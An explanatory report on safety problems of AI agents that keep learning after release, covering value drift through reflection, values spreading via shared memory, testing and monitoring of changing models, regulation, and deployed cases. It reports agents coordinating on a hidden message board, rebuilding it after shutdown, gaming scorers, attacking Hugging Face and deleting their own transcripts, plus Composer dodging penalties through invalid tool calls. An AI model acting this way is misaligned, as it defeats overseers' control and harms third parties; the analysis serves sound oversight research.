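An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes one way this could happen, in which an agent starts with several separate values and comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. His main human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, a goal that fits many of those intuitions but overrides others.

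Ngo describes a balance between simplicity and conservatism, his term for keeping the values one already has. An AI that valued both obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what people would want on reflection, which could be an improvement. One that valued emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might combine them into the goal of gaining influence over people.

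The migration shows how a reasonable step can go wrong. The agent must protect customer data and delete nothing until the company confirms. On day 20, it notices that the old database is poorly secured, so the two instructions seem to conflict. It reasons that the deletion rule was meant to protect the data, and that deleting the exposed copy would protect the data better. If it writes "protecting customer data comes first" in its notes, every later session starts from that conclusion. The note looks harmless, and the company might agree with it.

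Before agents had memory, such a conclusion disappeared at the end of the session. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could prompt this kind of reflection, including conflicts between goals and situations for which nobody has worked out what people want. Developers may also encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on those values and come to endorse them. A new view of the world can also change what seems to matter. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no sharp boundary between our future selves and other people, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about our future selves and not at all about other people.

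There is no good experimental evidence for this route in AI. The closest parallel Ngo offers is grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly generalises much better after further training. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions. But grokking concerns how networks learn facts and rules, which is very different from an agent revising its goals.

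The most serious objection is that agents may not need to question their goals at all. An agent can think hard about how to move a database without asking whether the move is worthwhile. The post argues that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals, though that habit may not extend to its highest-level goals.

Even an agent that notices a conflict between its values could leave it unresolved and follow whichever value seems stronger at the time, as people often do. People also leave some preferences unsystematised, and rarely try to make their taste in food consistent, for example. Ngo himself expects AIs to systematise less than humans, because he thinks their greater capacity and data will give them less need for simplicity. He also describes the opposite process, in which a broad value narrows. A model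 that values acquiring resources, but is trained only in settings where money is the resource, might end up valuing only money.

These doubts make a dramatic change look less likely than the small one in the migration example, where the agent only has to reinterpret a rule and save the result. Researchers could test for the small change fairly directly by training a model to follow one goal in some settings and a conflicting goal in others, then putting it in a setting where both apply and letting it save notes. If the agent followed its saved resolution in later sessions, even where only one goal applied, reflection would have caused a lasting change in its behaviour.

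### Values that spread between instances

A value that only one instance holds does little harm if it disappears with that instance. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that long-term memory could spread such a value to many instances.

Mallen assumes that developers will give agents memory shared across many instances because it is useful. For example, an agent working on a large program needs to know why earlier instances built it as they did. This assumption is the part of the argument most likely to be right, since subagents already share files such as CLAUDE.md.

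The next premise is that some instance will occasionally hold a value concerning long-term influence, even if the model almost never does. This is hard to rule out with enough instances, but nobody has measured how often it would happen.

The argument depends on such a value giving the instance a reason to pass it on. An instance that cares only about today's table gains nothing by persuading later instances of anything, but one that wants a certain outcome next year does gain, because later instances can work towards it. Values about long-term influence therefore have an advantage over others, and Mallen adds that many of them are dangerous. But the argument leaves out that a later instance has to adopt the value when it reads the note, and a model with good dispositions might ignore the note or report it.

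Mallen gives the example of an AI that dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems, a concern that might be justified. Most of the time the AI does nothing important about it, but occasionally it writes a note to make later instances care more, in a memory that people can't read. Over many rounds the concern could grow until instances secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

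Mallen calls the risk speculative and says that nobody has seen a clear case. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes the closest thing in real use, chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts other people could use to recreate the personas, though people had to do the copying. In the experiments covered earlier, new instances acted on unwanted goals in saved memory or continued another model's drift. Those experiments show that bad behaviour can pass through text, but they don't show an instance trying to pass it on.

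A sceptic could say that training selects for values much more strongly than memory does, so if years of training didn't give a model dangerous long-term values, a few months of competition between notes probably won't either. This is a good objection if developers guard against such values equally well in training and in memory, but it is weaker if they search hard for them during training and hardly check the memory.

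A shared memory gives an instance a direct way to send messages to later ones. If a developer instead updates the weights only according to people's ratings, an instance has no obvious way to do this, because people decide what the model learns. Training on the agents' own documents and conversations would open a similar channel through the weights. Mallen suggests keeping several independent memories, or clearing them periodically, so that a bad value can't reach every instance.

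The three routes could also reinforce each other. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a sequence in which poor training data gives an agent a bad goal that appears only in certain situations, reflection makes the goal general, and shared memory spreads it.

### Using later training to keep values steady

Learning after release could also help developers correct faults. With fixed weights, a developer that discovers a fault usually changes the system prompt or waits for the next model. With continual learning, the developer could train the fault away soon after the first reports, which might work more reliably than adding a line to the prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well.

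The same post suggests regular character training, which trains a model towards a stable set of traits and values. A developer could do a little of this training each day before putting the model back into use, as in a procedure the post attributes to Jackson and colleagues (2026). The hope is that deeply trained values would survive both bad incentives in the agent's work and the agent's own reflection.

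The replay experiments offer some support for this. DER kept refusals almost intact by including safety examples throughout the new training, whereas Shao and colleagues recovered only about three percentage points with safety training after the damage. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests timing matters. Daily training would fall between the two, correcting each day's changes before they build up.

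Daily character training would also have the limits of replay. Too much emphasis on caution could produce an agent that refuses ordinary work, and a developer can only reinforce values it has thought to include. In the migration example, the training might well preserve a general habit of asking before doing anything irreversible, but it would not preserve the company's rule about who has to confirm the deletion, because the developer's examples would contain nothing about this company.

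## Overseeing an agent that changes after it is tested

Safety testing depends on the agent staying the same after the test. Weight updates break this assumption, and so do saved notes, even though they leave the weights unchanged. A developer that retrained its model every day, even to keep the model's values steady, would give users a model each morning that nobody had fully tested.

### The model tested and the model used

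The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual process as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. UK AISI, for example, tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. If the developer then releases the same weights, the results apply to the product until the next version comes out.

Some products already change much faster than that. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. Suppose a developer ships a new checkpoint every five hours and an institute needs a week to test one. The developer will ship 33 more checkpoints during the test, so the institute's report will describe a model that is 33 versions old when it appears. If the institute starts a new test every 30 days, users will have a model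 177 versions newer than the one in the first report just before the second report arrives. To test every version for a week, the institute would have to run about 34 tests at once.

The number of versions doesn't measure how much a model has changed, since 33 small updates may matter less than one large one. The Oxford group uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how small updates could add up. CodeBot learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Over six months, it learns more about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, so it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them.

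None of these changes requires an attacker. The second is the most credible, because the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section found that models refused less often after harmless training. CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how fast any of these changes would happen.

An agent that learns only through notes keeps the weights that the institute tested, but its behaviour can still change. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write the probability of an agent's outputs as:

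p(· | zₛ,ₜ, x)

Here x is the current input and zₛ,ₜ is the agent's internal state after turn t of session s. The state includes earlier messages, saved memories and weights. In a frozen system it never changes, so the same question always produces the same distribution of answers. They divide systems that do change into three levels:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
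| In-context | The text in the context | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Notes and other stored records | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other system parameters | Across sessions |

Most agents in use are already at one of the first two levels. A test of a model with an empty memory therefore describes the migration agent better on day 1 than on day 20.

### Why testers can't easily imitate months of notes

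A tester could write 20 days of migration notes in an afternoon and give them to the agent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out that such a memory could be as large as a real one without having the same long chain of causes behind it. In a real migration, the agent reads its day 6 note on day 9, acts on it, and writes another note because of what happened. It rereads some notes constantly and deletes others. After several weeks, the memory contains whatever survived this process, rather than what a tester thought an agent might write.

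Letting the agent build its memory through simulated work would be more realistic but much more expensive. A large deployment produces far more experience than any testing budget can reproduce, and problems can take a long time to appear. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to give away refunds behaved well until about round 60, so it would have passed a 50-round test. Testers could instead copy memories from agents already in use. These memories reflect real use, but they contain customers' private records, and none exist before the first release.

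Developers might test an agent without realistic memories and hope the results carry over to deployment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough if the agent learns through text and its updates are sufficiently bounded. The previous section's memory experiments give reason for doubt because an agent's own notes from ordinary coding work sharply reduced its refusals. Newer models may be harder to influence this way, but a test with an empty memory would not show whether they are.

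### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which they call its trajectory. They describe behaviour at each moment by the agent's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Testers would first map how these could change, then try to forecast how they will change in a particular agent.

The tester would do this mapping in a sandbox, a simulated setting where many copies of the agent work through many sessions. Their inputs could follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the agent, or depend on what the agent chooses to do next. At regular intervals the tester would switch learning off, run ordinary safety tests, and switch learning back on. For the migration, a tester might simulate the job with 200 copies of the agent and check every five days whether each copy still asks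 before deleting a table. If 12 copies had stopped asking by day 20, the tester could compare their notes with those of the other 188.

Each run also produces training examples for a forecasting model. These pair an agent's state and upcoming inputs with the behaviour that testers later measured. In deployment, the model would warn the company that an agent is likely to stop asking, ideally before it does.

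Pacchiardi and colleagues propose such a sandbox but report no results from one. Their closest precedent is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. Forecasting an agent's behaviour over months of work is much harder.

Forecasting how an agent will change may even be impossible for some agents, because tiny differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If the difference between two agents doubled every ten sessions, a difference of 0.001, too small to notice, would reach about 1 after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 sessions.

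An agent's behaviour might also settle into one of several stable patterns, depending on its early experience. Every simulated run could end in a good pattern even if a rare sequence of events, or one that an attacker designed, would lead to a bad one. One bad run would be enough to show that a bad pattern exists, but testers couldn't rule one out however many runs ended well.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to avoid these problems by choosing how their agents learn. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings similar states closer together:

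‖U(z, e) − U(z′, e)‖ ≤ k‖z − z′‖, with k < 1

Here U is the update, z and z′ are two states, and e is an experience that both agents share. If k is 0.9, a difference between two agents shrinks to about 4% of its original size after 30 updates. That makes forecasting easier, but if two agents differed only because one of them heard the deletion rule on day 1, that difference would also nearly vanish after 30 daily updates. A company using such an agent would need to keep its rules in a file outside the part that learns.

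Another proposal is to stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts of its behavior are reliable, and to pause or reverse its learning if it becomes unpredictable. A migration agent could probably finish the job with what it had learned by then, but an agent deployed to keep improving for a year would lose much of its value.

### What overseers can do

The available measures depend on whether the agent learns through text or through weights.

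| Aim | If the agent learns through text | If the agent learns through weights |
|---|---|---|
| See what it has learned | Read the notes | Read a log of the training data, then test the model |
| Find what drives its behaviour | Alter notes and repeat the task | Look for changes in the model's internal features |
| Undo a change | Edit the notes or restore an old copy | Restore a checkpoint |
| Limit change | Limit what loads, or keep separate memories | Limit the distance from the tested version |
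| Test again | Test a copy of the agent with its memory | Test new versions before release or at intervals |

#### Reading and editing memory

A model can read agents' notes cheaply. If 10,000 agents each wrote 10,000 tokens of notes a day, a model priced at $8 per million input tokens could read them all for $800 a day. A filter can also check what an agent chose to keep, which is usually much less than it saw. Someone can delete a harmful note, whereas the Oxford group compares removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery.

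Judging the notes is harder than reading them. A note such as "Protecting customer data comes first" looks harmless unless the reader knows that the agent will use it to justify deleting a table. Mallen also warns that agents may be able to hide messages in ordinary text. A model that checks the memory might adopt a bad idea it finds there and fail to report it. He suggests also tracking simple statistics, such as how often agents refer to a particular memory, because these don't depend on the checker's judgement.

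Requiring readable notes could also make agents less capable if unreadable memories turn out to work better. Deleting a note does not undo what the agent has already done because of it, or remove later notes that repeat the idea.

#### Checking whether the notes matter

An overseer who reads an agent's notes learns little about its future behaviour if the agent ignores them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use their saved experience by damaging it and measuring whether the agents still succeeded. They studied four memory systems, all with fixed weights, in nine test environments. The saved experience included raw records of earlier runs and short lessons drawn from them.

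Shuffling or replacing the raw records usually hurt performance, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference, even with larger models. In a system that saved only lessons, removing them made the agent less successful at four sets of web tasks. But replacing their content with meaningless symbols had almost no effect and sometimes slightly improved performance. The agent apparently benefited from having a block of text in that position, regardless of what the text said.

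If the migration agent's notes include the lesson "ask before deleting", the company can't assume the agent has learned caution. The agent may be imitating old runs in which it happened to ask. Likewise, deleting a bad lesson might not change the agent's behavior if the records of the runs it came from remain.

However, Zhao and colleagues mostly measured whether agents succeeded, so they could have missed changes that a damaged lesson made to how an agent worked. Other experiments found that saved memories made agents much less safe, so some notes clearly affect behavior, and an overseer has to find out which ones.

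The direct way to test a note's effect is to alter it, repeat the task and compare the results. For 200 notes with 20 runs each, this takes 4,000 runs, plus some with the original memory. Altering notes in groups takes fewer runs, and the overseer can then look more closely at any group that makes a difference. As with written plans, a second copy of the same advice can hide a note's effect.

#### Restoring checkpoints

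A developer that ships a checkpoint every five hours produces 144 in 30 days. If each is 140 gigabytes, storing them all takes about 20 terabytes, a small expense for a company that trains models. The developer can then find the first faulty version by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. With 144 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests.

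This search works only if the fault persists once it appears and the developer has a quick test for it. If each test takes a week, the search could last two months. It also fails if the fault appears only when the agent has certain notes in memory, unless the developer has saved the memory along with the weights. Restoring a checkpoint can't bring back a deleted table, so the company also needs an ordinary backup of its database.

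#### Limiting the size of updates

The Oxford group proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the tested version. The distance has to be measured from that version, because a limit on each update, like PPO's, doesn't limit the total change.

Developers could measure how far the weights have moved, but small changes in weights can have large effects. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts would be closer to what people care about. But the migration agent needs its deletion rule at perhaps one moment in 30 days, and a model that got only that moment wrong would look almost unchanged on average. A tight limit on change also hinders the agent most when it has the most to learn, such as in its first week at a new company.

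Another proposal is to freeze the parts of a model responsible for safety and let only the others learn. Chan suggests a similar separation, inspired by the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which new experience mostly changes the beliefs at the edge and people are reluctant to give up central ones, such as the rules of logic. It is unclear whether developers can separate a model's values this cleanly. A frozen layer can still behave differently when the layers before it change, as the previous section's equation for a layer's output shows.

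#### Testing again

Chan's main argument is that current methods for training a model to be safe and for testing its safety assume the model is static, are applied before release, and cost too much to repeat continually. How serious the problem is depends on how many models there are, how often they update, and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

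Repeating the same tests creates another problem, because models might adapt to them. An agent that learns from every conversation also learns from the test. Testing a copy with learning switched off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest for their sandboxes, prevents this. But a developer who keeps only the updates that pass is still selecting for good test results, so some of the tests have to stay secret or change.

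Chan thinks some methods that need fewer resources may still work. Classifiers can check a model's outputs while it is in use, and probes that read its activations can perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. Metamorphic tests check that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should respect traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, but an agent that deletes every table without asking would pass a test of whether it treats all tables alike. Chan says nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

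The Oxford group hopes that researchers will eventually check a model's internal structure after each batch of updates. For example, if 50 internal features produced the model's refusals, a program could check whether those 50 still worked, perhaps before its behaviour changed. No mature method for this exists yet, because current techniques describe a model at one moment and don't follow its features through training.

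For now, the most practical approach is to make learning less continuous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, recommends collecting experience during use, updating the model offline, testing both old and new skills, and releasing the update only if it passes. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that continuous assurance doesn't require constantly rerunning every test. A developer could run an hour of tests on every checkpoint and a full week of tests every month. Users would get improvements a little later, and a problem that only the weeklong tests can detect could still affect them for several weeks before the developer finds it.

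An agent that keeps learning after release is also harder to monitor with another model, because it may develop behaviour the monitor's developers never saw or rely on memories the monitor can't read.

### How the law treats systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has rules for this case, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. If a system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider must also have assessed it in advance (European Commission, *Recital 128*). Article 15 of the Act requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs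 for its later operation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024).

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment also changed Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording.

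It is unclear how much learning a provider can approve in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2026) notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one leaves more room for later changes. In one of its examples, a hospital uses several AI systems in sequence. The first estimates a patient's risk, and its provider updates it within a plan declared in advance. The update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but a later system that raises alarms was set up for the old estimates and may now perform worse. The risk to patients may therefore have changed substantially even though no single system has.

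A provider can set an accuracy range for a risk score beforehand, but this is much harder for an agent meant to learn things nobody listed. The migration agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an assessed starting point for comparison. CERRE's proposed list of relevant changes includes new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts as well as retraining. If regulators follow it, a change in text could count as a modification, just as a change in weights could.

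The United States has a similar arrangement for medical software. The Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. It can then make those changes without a new application. This suits planned improvements to a narrow product but, like the European exception, offers little help with open-ended learning.

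US state laws don't treat every updated model as a new one. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable models, requires a transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers have to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer that judged each five-hour update separately might never find a substantial one, even if the model changed a great deal over a year. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, had an exception for predetermined learning much like Europe's.

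SB 53 and parts of the EU's Act also use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. Wilf-Townsend argues that training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps gaining new ones in use. Continual learning also makes it less clear who should pay for harm. In his example, a developer makes sure its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but had the least ability to notice it. The developer could have noticed it by monitoring each customer's copy, but would then also have seen every client's private business.

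## What deployed agents do today

The insurance model in Wilf-Townsend's example learns to discriminate because one office's daily work changes its weights. Few agents in use in December 2026 could fail this way, because their developers keep the weights fixed between releases. Almost everything these agents keep during a long job is text. The main documented exception is Cursor, which updates a coding model from its users' behaviour every few hours.

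### Long runs and time horizons

The most quoted measure of how much agents can do alone is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, and a and b are fitted separately for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

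METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The measure also treats independent pieces of work separately, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, much of the database migration is short work even if it takes a month, because copying each table is a small task. The agent needs a long horizon for the work that ties the tables together, such as noticing on day 20 that a choice made on day 6 has broken the invoices.

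METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that model's horizon at 80% reliability was about four hours. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal capability index, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

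Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

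Naam mainly objects that the test tasks are too tidy. He calculates that on real work inside AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. These numbers are much lower than Todd's, but they depend heavily on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success on real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks may still fail one in five 15-minute tasks, so a company can't make a long job safe just by cutting it into short pieces.

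Time horizons are weak evidence of whether plans survive in text. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and compares agents with people who are new to the work. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as those people. An agent with months of good notes might gain some of that advantage, but a test that starts every run without earlier notes can't measure it.

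The better evidence that agents carry plans in text is how they work. A new instance with fixed weights can continue yesterday's job only by using what the harness gives it or what it can find in its environment. The details of the plan are therefore almost certainly held there rather than in the weights, though this doesn't show how well the agent follows them.

### Personal agents that start work unprompted

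A personal agent may have to keep a plan for longer than any coding job lasts. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". In December it extended them to its cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a Dot can take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments within the user's budget. It might also find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and request a refund once the user approves.

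The apartment search is fully a persistent plan because the user states it once and it has to produce actions weeks later, between unrelated errands. In the television case, the user never asked for anything, so the Dot, or the software that runs it, has to generate the subgoal from a purchase record and a general idea of what the user would want.

OpenAI says Dots learn what matters to the user, which is compatible with ordinary saved text. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra, learn from feedback, and carry context across channels, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. Loading the same record in both places would be enough for that. An adapter for each user could also store preferences, but many people share GPT-6 Astra, and a private note is the simpler explanation for what a Dot retains about one of them. The deletion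 test would help distinguish the two. If a Dot kept choosing aisle seats after its user had erased every note and past conversation, the preference would have to be stored elsewhere, unless the Dot had inferred it again from old bookings.

Dots also show that a product's autonomy depends little on memory alone. When a Dot has no assigned task, it does background research through its user's connected apps. In this mode it can only read, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. It therefore has a lot of discretion over what to research but almost none over how to act on what it finds. OpenAI could change how much discretion it has in either area without changing the model or its memories.

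Dots compete with Meta's Muse, which the market research firm Sensor Tower estimates had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. The Indian Express also lists Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, and Microsoft's Autopilot as competitors. So far these products are better evidence that people want agents with long-running plans than that the plans succeed. Descriptions of what a Dot can do come mostly from OpenAI, and some demonstrations at the launch event did not go smoothly. Such an agent can also go wrong when it loses one sentence, as happened when Summer Yue's agent started to empty an inbox.

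### The agents behind the Hugging Face breach

A recent case of a plan held in text comes from testing rather than deployment. In mid-2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure the model's full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

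According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*, OpenAI's researchers traced the hidden message board to May, when agents with nearly impossible tasks began leaving each other requests for help. Staff didn't notice for roughly two months. OpenAI shut the board down on July 4, after the activity caused an internal outage, but the agents built another within days.

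METR investigated the second board in detail. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that a single agent set it up and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the next several days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per agent. They shared discoveries and split large problems into smaller jobs. One agent became a coordinator and issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those posted while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 runs METR sampled, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

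Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and at first they looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who puts the number of impossible tasks at roughly 200. The agents' search for answers led to the attack on Hugging Face, which no person had asked for and none of the original tasks required.

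In the earlier hard case of a shared message board, work faded once the board was gone. Here, the agents started again after OpenAI deleted the board. Either some of them still had the old messages or knew of their effects, or the model itself tended to look for other agents when it got stuck. The second explanation is worth considering because, according to Shivam, agents had left notes for each other during training runs in May. If the notes helped them score better, training would have strengthened the habit, but this is only a hypothesis. Testing it would require fresh instances with no access to any earlier board, working on impossible tasks with a new place to write.

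The agents' assignments were text, and the agents acted with a great deal of autonomy. They worked for days without human direction, chose goals far outside their tasks, and resumed after OpenAI closed their channel. Anyone who argues that only plans in weights can make agents hard to redirect has to explain this case.

It also weakens the idea that plans in text are safe because people can read them. The first board was readable for two months before staff found it. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had worked out how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, so a harness log is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it. OpenAI plans to restrict internet access, isolate its test environments more strictly, spend more on monitoring the models' reasoning, and pause some activity when staff can't quickly explain an alert.

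### How Cursor updates weights from live use

Cursor's first model to learn this way was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

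0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours suggestions that have at least that chance. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other parts of the code.) The update uses the policy gradient, which in the notation of this report is:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and R is the reward. Training makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The average must be over the current model's own actions, so after each update the old data no longer quite fits, and Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. According to the post, one round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

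The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If people were typing about as much as before, they accepted roughly the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to ignore fewer bad ones.

Composer is a much larger step, because it is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor also trains it in simulated coding environments, but it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

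1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch any significant loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

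Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Updates raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and reduced delay by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Cursor's post gives no margins of error, but they would add up quickly if the process produced them repeatedly. The reward signal is noisy, and each training step needs a large batch of data, which also limits how much any single user can affect the result.

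Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward didn't penalise asking too many questions. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits had started to fall steeply, and changed the reward.

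Both problems come from the same arithmetic that made Tab work. Suppose a risky edit has a 40% chance of earning +1 and a 60% chance of earning −1. Its expected reward is −0.2, so an action that always earns 0 is better. This suited Tab, because making no suggestion is often the most helpful thing a suggestion tool can do. But it let an agent with a job to finish score better by avoiding risky edits than by attempting them.

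These are the clearest examples from a commercial product of a model learning whatever its job rewards, the first route described in the earlier section on changing goals. They don't show that Composer acquired a goal of avoiding blame, since a tendency to ask questions before risky edits is enough to explain the second case. Anyone who saw that tendency in a single session would probably have approved of it. It was visible only as a trend across many users, and a developer of the migration agent would also have to look across many users to see that the agent was counting rows less often.

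Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users complain, whereas a simulation just gives a cheating model a higher score. Most of Composer's interactions are short, and feedback arrives within an hour. The argument is persuasive for faults that users notice soon, but less so for those found much later, such as a missing row that nobody looks for until the annual audit. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to be rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

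Cursor's detailed descriptions of both models are strong evidence that live updates of this kind happen. It is less clear how common they are. Cursor's Tab post calls the approach unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work, then release a new model every few months. Anthropic's guarantee of fixed weights for each model ID fits this pattern. A company that follows it can still train its next model on users' conversations, but it can spend months testing that model before release.

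### One agent's plan in its own weights

Composer is updated by training on live work, but this doesn't store a user's plan in its weights. All users share each new checkpoint, and training averages across their work, so one user's unfinished steps are lost.

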